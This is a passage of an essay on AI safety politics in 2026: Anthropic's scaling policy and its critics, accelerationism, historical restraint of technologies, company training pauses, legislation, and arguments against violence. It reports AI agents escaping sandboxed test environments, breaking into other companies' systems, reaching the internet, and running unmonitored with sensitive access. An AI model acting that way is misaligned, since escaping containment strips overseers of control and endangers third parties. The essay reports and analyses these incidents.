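Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if the measures were not ready, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, a risk report every three to six months, and approval of major advances by senior officers and the board. Anthropic also lists measures it thinks every developer should have to take, but does not commit to taking them alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change the contents whenever it likes.

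A serious argument for the change is that a company that stopped by itself might fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. But the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen them. The February decision also weakens the case for joining more than most of the other complaints do. That case requires the careful company to behave differently from its rivals when it has the most to lose by doing so, and the commitment to pause was its clearest promise to do that.

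Some employees lost confidence, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that days after Coxon's accusation, Amodei joined the heads of OpenAI and Meta in calling for slower development so that safety measures could catch up.

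The risk reports give outsiders something to check. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first one in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In the second report, a 186-page document published in August, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other problems the company described, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

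Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agrees that the risk is low. METR's agreement is more reassuring about present models than about later ones, because doubtful methods may fail to show when the risk is no longer low.

The harshest public criticism came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. Signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI. They include Nate Soares, the leaders of PauseAI,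 and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

The organizers' strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's own share prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about uncontrollable systems while boasting to investors of a competitive advantage. Both statements could be accurate, but a company that profits from the cycle has less reason to stop it.

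In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work, and that this discourages researchers from criticizing the company. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares, so their influence may grow. If the center is right, the calculation above omits another harm of joining, the loss of independent critics. METR's review and the center's statement show that criticism continues, though nobody can measure how much criticism people withhold.

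Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement, but Amodei had already answered similar charges from Nathan Calvin, who works for an advocacy group. Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's nine charges include $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the February decision, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, but conceded the company could have handled the bill better.

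He also listed things the company had done at its own expense. Its filters against biological weapons block so many innocent questions that biologists joke about them and competitors mention them in sales pitches. It refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. It was one of the few at the time to call for the government to have the power to block new models. These sacrifices are substantial, and they make it hard to believe that the company's concern for safety is only advertising. But a sincere company can still add more risk by contributing to the race than it removes.

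The critics disagree about whether Anthropic lobbies for stricter or weaker rules. The investor David Sacks, quoted by Fortune (2026), accuses Amodei of seeking rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. The Center for AI Safety accuses the company of trying to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, the California law on frontier AI. Some of them may be referring to different bills. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that softened an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed.

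In late November, Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on self-improving AI and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where the limit should be. A published limit that someone outside the company could enforce would answer the critics better than another list of sacrifices.

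### Speeding up defense, or everything

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change which technologies arrive first. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include air filters, early detection of epidemics, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and systems that help readers judge whether a claim is true. He argues that people who can easily defend themselves have less need for a powerful authority to protect them, and he cites Switzerland as a place that had both freedom and mountains that made it easy to defend.

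This avoids asking people to trust a company or a government with great power, as many plans for AI safety do. People can also install air filters without a treaty. But many tools help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them and helps a thief break in, so it matters who gets it first.

Anthropic tried something close to Buterin's idea in 2026. Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. It first offered them to selected partners for defense against hackers, and he believes many companies secured their systems in that time.

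A head start of this kind helps only if defenders use it thoroughly. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If defenders repair 900 of the flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is still 39 percent. It falls to about 5 percent only if they repair 990.

A superintelligence might find kinds of attack nobody had prepared for, so defense is also less reliable against it than against human criminals. To address this risk, Buterin suggested in a January 2025 follow-up first making people legally liable for harm done with AI and then, if that proved too weak, preparing to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new authorization every week from several international bodies, which could approve only all the chips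 or none, so that no government could favor its own companies. This proposal is close to what campaigners for a pause want.

Verdon's movement, *effective accelerationism* (e/acc), would speed up everything. Verdon and other writers, most of them pseudonymous, launched it online in 2022. They drew on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by an energy source tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of that energy. They see life, markets and AI as successive steps in this process and want civilization to keep growing. Kaczynski described a similar process in his theory of self-propagating systems, but he expected it to end in ruin.

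Even if matter does tend to disperse more energy, this would not make accelerationist politics right, just as the tendency of bodies to age does not make aging good. Accelerationists have two better arguments. The first is that safety rules will give a few companies and officials control over everyone else, a fear that helps explain why Verdon could sign a statement against Anthropic's "attempt to amass power". The second is that if AI would cure diseases, people will die because of delays.

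The second argument can be quantified. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean six million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points. An accelerationist who accepts that AI might kill everyone therefore has to argue that a delay would hardly reduce that risk, or that it would increase other risks, such as tyranny.

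### Resignation and "Death with Dignity"

Someone who thinks none of this will work may stop trying. The best argument for resignation is that a person with no special skill or influence can spend years frightened and angry about AI without changing anything, and might do better to spend that time with her children. That is a reasonable decision for one person, but it does not show that nothing anyone does will matter. If thousands of constituents each decide that writing to their member of parliament about AI is pointless, the member may never receive a letter about it.

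In his 2022 post on "death with dignity," Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against giving up, although the post at first reads like resignation. He writes that survival is out of reach, so people should help humanity die with a little more dignity. But when an imagined reader asks whether this means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he calls the idea ridiculous and asks, "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" When another asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke, his answer leaves room for doubt.

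He defines dignity as work that improves the chance of survival, however small that chance is, and he measures it in *log odds*. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of dignity, whatever the starting point. Going from a 50 percent chance to 67 percent earns one unit, and so does going from 0.001 percent to 0.002 percent. The first improvement saves far more lives in expectation, but nobody gets to choose the starting point, and people in a nearly hopeless position can still reach a goal set in these units.

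Measuring in log odds also discourages desperate gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent, and a drastic scheme is equally likely to raise it to 3 percent or cut it to 0.1 percent. The average is 1.55 percent, so someone who counts only expected survival would go ahead. In base-2 log odds, the scheme gains about 1.6 if it succeeds and loses about 3.3 if it fails, so it is a bad bet. Yudkowsky warns readers against schemes they would reject as foolish or wrong if they felt less desperate, though he does not make this calculation.

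He also warns against false hope. People who cannot bear the real odds may assume that some part of the problem will be easy and plan accordingly. One such assumption may do little harm, but each additional one makes the plan less likely to fit the real situation. A safety researcher might assume that her company will build the decisive system first, that its methods will work on that system, that its managers will wait for her results, and that no rival will release something worse in the meantime. If each assumption has an even chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 6 percent, and she has no plan for the other 94 percent of cases.

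## Can the development of a technology be stopped?

Whether it makes sense to revolt, campaign, join a company or wait depends partly on whether people can stop a technology that somebody badly wants to build. Ellul, Kaczynski and Heidegger argued about this mostly from theory, but there is also a historical record of people trying. Sometimes they have stopped a technology, so that almost nobody developed or used it. More often they have slowed it, so that it arrived later or in fewer places. Many of the new rules on AI only let outsiders watch what developers are doing.

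### Four cases of restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, genes spliced together from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, biologists everywhere complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited the riskiest. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

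A team in San Francisco broke those rules in 1977 by cloning a rat insulin gene in a carrier that the institutes had not yet approved. The team destroyed the clones and started again. From 1979 the institutes relaxed the rules, because years of experiments had turned up no harm, and in 1982 regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months and the strictest rules a few years. Biologists slowed their own field to find out whether it was safe, which is what many supporters of an AI pause want.

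The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons, came much closer to stopping a technology. At first it only required countries to halve their use of the gases by the end of the century. Later amendments obliged rich countries to end production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Members could not trade in the gases with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and a fund paid much of the poorer countries' costs. Every country eventually joined. Around 2013, someone began violating the treaty. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere noticed that one of the gases was declining too slowly, and they traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after they published the discovery in 2018. The treaty's enforcement, which Kaczynski's forest kingdoms lacked, has worked for nearly forty years, with some corrections along the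 way.

Human reproductive cloning has a similar record, although no worldwide treaty bans it. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year 19 European countries had signed an agreement against cloning people, and dozens of countries have since outlawed it. Nobody has shown that they cloned a human being, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys two decades after Dolly. But few people want a clone, most attempts to clone animals fail, and couples who cannot conceive usually have other treatments. The case shows that a ban can last almost thirty years when hardly anyone wants to break it.

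Nuclear power is a harder test, because many people wanted it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has examined why some countries held back. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance from 1964, when a utility gave up a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California, and lists an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's 2011 decision to close its plants. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants and had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so restraint on using the technology also slowed its development.

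The public can restrain a technology without having judged its dangers correctly. Opponents of nuclear power slowed it in some countries and stopped it in a few, although France and China kept building. The opponents may have been wrong, since AI Impacts estimates that holding back nuclear power costs billions of dollars and causes thousands of deaths a year, largely because the alternative was often coal.

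### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, judge each new technology by what it would do to the family and the congregation. Each congregation of a few dozen families follows largely unwritten rules, which its members reaffirm before communion twice a year. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, church leaders ruled against telephones in the home around 1910. They later let neighbors share one in a shed, where it is available for emergencies and business but does not interrupt dinner. Members may hire a car and driver but may not own a car, because owners could easily drift away from their neighbors.

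These rules have lasted more than a century, while the Amish population has doubled about every twenty years. The Amish are a counterexample to Kaczynski's account of the car, in which people lose the freedom to refuse a technology once society has adapted to it. They foresaw this adaptation and organized their lives so that they could still travel by horse. Kaczynski could reply that they rely on industrial society for hospitals, hired drivers and defense, and that mobile phones are now spreading among Amish builders who need them for work. The rules are also harsh for anyone who disagrees, since a baptized member who buys a car and keeps it faces shunning.

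The main limitation of the Amish approach for AI is that the Amish restrict only themselves. This protects them from the effects of owning a car, but it would not protect them from a misaligned superintelligence that somebody built in California.

### Where restraint failed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then built the largest program in history to make them. It hid much of the work in institutes that claimed to develop vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI Impacts cites the program as the best example of a government doing in secret what nearly everyone condemns. The convention has no inspectors, and a laboratory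 that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows it for a vaccine.

Governments have done better with nuclear weapons, and diplomacy has greatly slowed their spread without stopping it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. American promises of protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled the six it had made. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect.

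An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no pause followed. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company the same year. The signers had no way to inspect companies, penalize them or assure them that rivals would stop too, so a company that paused would have risked falling behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Using them to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signers also wanted time to write shared safety rules, which people could have done without stronger models.

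### Grace's case against inevitability

Despite this mixed record, many people talk as though technology cannot be resisted. An ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston complains in Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that people now liken anyone who resists AI to the weavers who opposed mechanical looms. The best-known answer from someone worried about AI is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. She observed that people in her circle had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed persuading others not to build a bad one as hopelessly ambitious.

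Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or moral concern, including fracking, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and many kinds of medical research. The American drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

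She also criticizes people for treating every pressure as infinitely strong. They assume a delay is worthless if it cannot last forever, or a rule is useless if one project might evade it. She thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everybody has an incentive to break. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, she thinks leaders would need little enforcement if they believed a particular AI system would kill them too. Countries with very different cultures have separately adopted similar limits on altering human embryos, and China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

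Some of Grace's examples are weaker than others. People neglected penicillin rather than deliberately restraining it, so its history doesn't help those who want to restrain a technology on purpose. Every company that wanted to sell a strep vaccine in the United States faced the same regulator, so no company had to hold back while a competitor went ahead. Grace admits that some of the weapons on her list may not be very useful.

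AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore uses a stricter test, counting only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated three: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and *geoengineering*, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The project estimates the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and the cost at perhaps a thousandth of that. Most climate scientists still avoided the subject for decades. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years, so a norm against pursuing a technology can weaken quickly, even one that has held despite trillions of dollars in possible benefits.

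AI Impacts itself notes that even in these cases the benefits would have gone to the public, and that it is not clear any company or official could have captured them. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier would have saved many thousands of lives but would not necessarily have sold more doses. Also, nobody has counted the failed attempts at restraint, so a list of successes can show that restraint is possible but not how often it works.

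### What the successes share, and whether AI is similar

The more successful cases tend to be those in which few people or companies could make the technology, outsiders could see them making it, users had an alternative, and those who gave it up lost little money or power.

| Technology | Few producers | Visible | Substitutes | Small loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Other experiments | Yes | Paused, then regulated |
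| Chlorofluorocarbons | Yes | Yes | Other gases | Yes | Nearly stopped |
| Human cloning | Yes | Partly | Fertility treatment | Yes | No known case |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Coal and gas | Partly | Slowed in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | An ally's protection | No | Spread slowed |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | No | Nuclear weapons | No | Not stopped |
| Most advanced AI | Yes, for now | Partly | Weaker AI | No | Undecided |

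Seven cases cannot prove a rule, especially when the conditions were identified afterward. But the table suggests where an attempt to restrain AI would be strongest and weakest.

Few companies build advanced AI, which favors restraint. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company all endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. In farming or software, four people could hardly have spoken for most of the industry. Berkowitz adds that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Anthropic's Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months. By his reasoning, any longer delay needs China's agreement.

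AI development is only partly visible from outside. Anyone can see a large data center, but AI Impacts points out that one training a dangerous AI system may look the same as one updating a search engine. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. If governments required it everywhere, regulators would know far more about AI companies than anyone knew about the Soviet institutes.

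Many users could substitute weaker or more specialized AI. Keep The Future Human argues that such "Tool AI" would remain an enormous industry even under limits on computing power. A hospital does not need a superintelligence to read scans, but a general who wants to outthink every rival or a company that hopes to replace its whole staff may accept nothing less. Still, substitutes can come after a ban as well as before it. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, dropped its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely.

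AI fails the last condition. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most ever, and a company can keep the profits from AI much more easily than anyone could have kept the benefits of geoengineering. States also expect AI to give them military power. Chlorofluorocarbons were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas an AI company that gave up advanced AI would have little left to sell.

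The comparison is less comforting because, as AI Impacts points out, partial restraint may not be enough for AI. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants about twice as bad as one, so closing half of them is half a success. But a single superintelligence might endanger everyone, and if governments controlled it as well as they have controlled nuclear weapons, several states would still have it.

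Together, these conditions make a slowdown of the most advanced AI realistic. They also make a permanent, worldwide stop unlikely unless governments change their view of what they would gain by building such AI. Grace's example of the sand is relevant because what people think they would lose by giving up a technology depends on what they believe it will do.

### The company pauses of 2026

No laboratory paused in 2023, but two did in 2026, each for its own reasons. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects OpenAI's August decision to slow training with an escape of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a late stage of training,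 on models it meant to release, and left its largest planned training run on hold.

A second pause followed on September 20, after an AI agent in training got out of a supposedly sealed environment and reached another company's chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set other AI agents to look for weaknesses, they found some limited way onto the internet through almost every service it had left connected to its training systems. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with live internet access cut off. It had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its stricter requirements slow releases, but it released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

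Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the pace of work has doubled, as METR estimated, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still do in one year what would have taken 92 weeks at last year's pace, instead of 104. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one model and did not stop its other work.

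Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve its successors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this delay hopelessly small. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the rule would add only 84 days.

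Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The author accepts that the delay is probably real, because the company had already disclosed one to investors in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, or of whether restraint costs a company much.

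These pauses slowed particular projects by days or weeks and stopped nothing. They disprove the claim that a company in a race will never hold back unless its rivals do, but they also show how little it will hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he asks for a law that would slow it. Other companies want less restraint than he does. StartupCafe's *Noi chiar credem cu sinceritate că AI ar putea ucide toţi oamenii* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rejected a pause, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each laboratory to set its own pace.

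### Voters and governments in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A poll has no effect by itself, but this one gives politicians evidence that restraint would be popular. It doesn't show how much growth or convenience voters would give up for it.

On November 3, American voters opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. These votes can block or restrict construction, which slows AI development a little by making computing power scarcer. But companies can build in another county or abroad, and the opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution.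 Perhaps the best reason to take this local resistance seriously is that the same kind grew into national movements against nuclear power.

Congress could do more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is currently law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is aimed most directly at slowing development because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

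A federal agency that can refuse approval might be stricter than its founders intended. AI Impacts observes that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but seldom thank them for approving something good. This is one reason regulators have held back nuclear plants and medical trials that might have been very valuable.

The state laws mostly make AI developers easier to monitor. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours to report such incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A company that dislikes bad publicity may delay a model because of these laws, but none of them requires it to. Some of these companies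 also spend about $1 billion every week or two, roughly a thousand times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

Agreements between governments and companies are weaker still. The two described here provide only for monitoring AI, not for stopping its development. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal checks, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which signatories promise shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It has no deadlines, and neither the United States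 nor China signed.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue it when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, which are again mostly ways of watching the technology. The Montreal Protocol also began with a modest agreement, a 1985 convention that required countries to do little more than cooperate on research, and they agreed on limits two years later. Watching can therefore be a first step, if someone uses the findings to set limits in time.

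### What this means for Kaczynski and Heidegger

Kaczynski was wrong that people cannot give up one dangerous technology and keep the rest. They have done without chlorofluorocarbons and human clones for decades, and industrial society has carried on. He could answer that these things were easy to give up because they were never important to the system's power. That is a serious reply, but it narrows his claim to saying that states will not give up a technology that makes them much stronger than their rivals. Even the narrower claim has exceptions, since Japan and Germany could build nuclear weapons and have chosen not to, though both are protected by an ally that has them.

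Kaczynski was right that restraint weakens unless people maintain it. Someone cheated on the ozone treaty after 25 years, and the taboo on geoengineering weakened within two years. He was also right to expect the most trouble where rivals can gain power in secret, as the Soviet Union tried to do. Advanced AI offers that kind of power, so the part of his argument that holds up is also the part that applies most directly to AI.

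Heidegger's claim that no commission could "brake or direct" the atomic age holds up less well. Referendums, regulators and treaties did slow nuclear power and the spread of nuclear weapons. This record doesn't refute his deeper claim that no committee can change the way people see the world. But the negotiators at Montreal compared costs and measured chemicals, and the voters in November worried about their water and their bills. They all treated nature as something to measure and manage, and many of them still got results. The Amish come closest to asking what a device means before they accept it, but they back their answer with enforced rules, in which Heidegger placed no hope.

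## Does violence work, and could it be justified?

Laws, treaties and campaigns have slowed some technologies, but most took years. A person who expects AI to kill everyone sooner may decide that lawful methods are too slow, and that any means of prevention are allowed when everyone may die. Kaczynski reasoned similarly when he called for ending industrial society whatever the consequences.

### If everyone may die, is anything allowed?

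The danger alone does not justify this conclusion. A woman may kill a man who is trying to murder her, but she may not kill a bystander to save herself, and she may not kill the attacker if locking a door would be enough. Philosophers who write about just wars apply similar conditions to states. An argument for attacking people who build AI therefore needs five more premises:

- The danger is certain enough to justify killing.
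- The attack would reduce it.
- No less harmful method would work.
- The attack would spare the innocent.
- The attacker has the right to decide on everyone else's behalf.

People who have studied the danger for years disagree widely about how likely it is. Even a 10 percent risk is a good reason to march, because an unnecessary march does little harm. Killing requires a much stronger justification, and most legal systems allow it only against an attack that is under way or about to begin. Someone might reply that a 10 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million deaths on average, so even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh one life.

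However, the same multiplication applies to the harm an attack might do. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of causing a delay that cuts the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. The average benefit is 0.005 points. Suppose it also has a 20 percent chance of discrediting the campaign for a treaty that would cut the risk by ten points, and that this would make the treaty one percentage point less likely. The average harm is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.02 points. On balance the attack raises the risk by 0.015 points, which means 1.2 million more deaths on average. Other numbers would reverse the result, so the size of the catastrophe cannot settle whether an attack is justified without evidence about what attacks do.

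Lawful methods are also still available. In 2026 Americans voted on data centers, members of Congress proposed three bills on frontier AI, and two leading companies delayed some of their training. Even if these methods are too slow, that is a reason for violence only if violence would be faster. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had no lawful means left, knew that he was murdering millions of people, and had a plan for taking over the government. Their example shows that political killing can be justified, but only under demanding conditions.

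The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people lose their protection against defensive force by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. But responsibility for advanced AI is spread among thousands of people, many of whom took their jobs to make it safer and may be succeeding. Attacks also hurt people who have no part in developing AI. Lubrano (2026) reports in *War Against Technology* that sabotage by an anarchist network in Berlin last winter, partly in protest at AI's energy use, cut power to 45,000 homes.

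The premise about authority may be the hardest to defend. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people who each judge whether a drastic act would do good. If any of them can carry it out alone, it takes only one person's misjudgment for a harmful act to happen. If 1,000 worried people each independently have a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent. If someone reaches this conclusion and nearly everyone with the same fears rejects it, he has good reason to suspect that he is wrong.

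### Force used by states

In a March 2023 *TIME* article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce with military force if necessary. If a country outside the agreement was assembling the chips for such a run, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent these runs. Many readers remembered only that he wanted to bomb data centers. In a note he later added to the article, he answered that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it.

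Force under a treaty can meet conditions that a private attack cannot. Governments announce the rule in advance, so a developer can avoid the penalty by obeying, and they can apply the rule to their own companies too. Inspectors and intelligence services can check a suspicion before anyone acts on it, and voters can remove leaders who acted wrongly. An alliance of major powers might be able to stop AI development everywhere, which no individual could do.

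But an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty is still an act of war. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, and training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the bombing led Iraq to begin a more determined weapons program in secret. A government whose data center was bombed might similarly hide the next one.

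Suppose a strike carries a 1 percent risk of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people. That is 20 million deaths on average, so in a world of 8 billion people, the strike saves lives only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. A government that believed the data center had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would think the strike well worth the risk, but one that put the chance at 0.1 percent would not. A government's decision to use force therefore depends on the same disputed estimate as the private attacker's, though governments have better means of examining it.

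### What violent and nonviolent campaigns have achieved

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms tested whether terrorism gets results. He identified 42 policy aims pursued by the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. The groups had achieved only three of these aims, or 7 percent, even when partial achievement was counted as success. Hezbollah accounted for two and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka for one. Both attacked military targets more often than civilians. The groups that mostly attacked civilians had achieved none of their aims.

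Abrahms thinks people infer what an attacker wants from the harm he does. When a group kills civilians to obtain a limited concession, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, and so they see no point in bargaining. Someone who used violence to get an AI treaty might likewise convince the public that people who want a treaty are dangerous.

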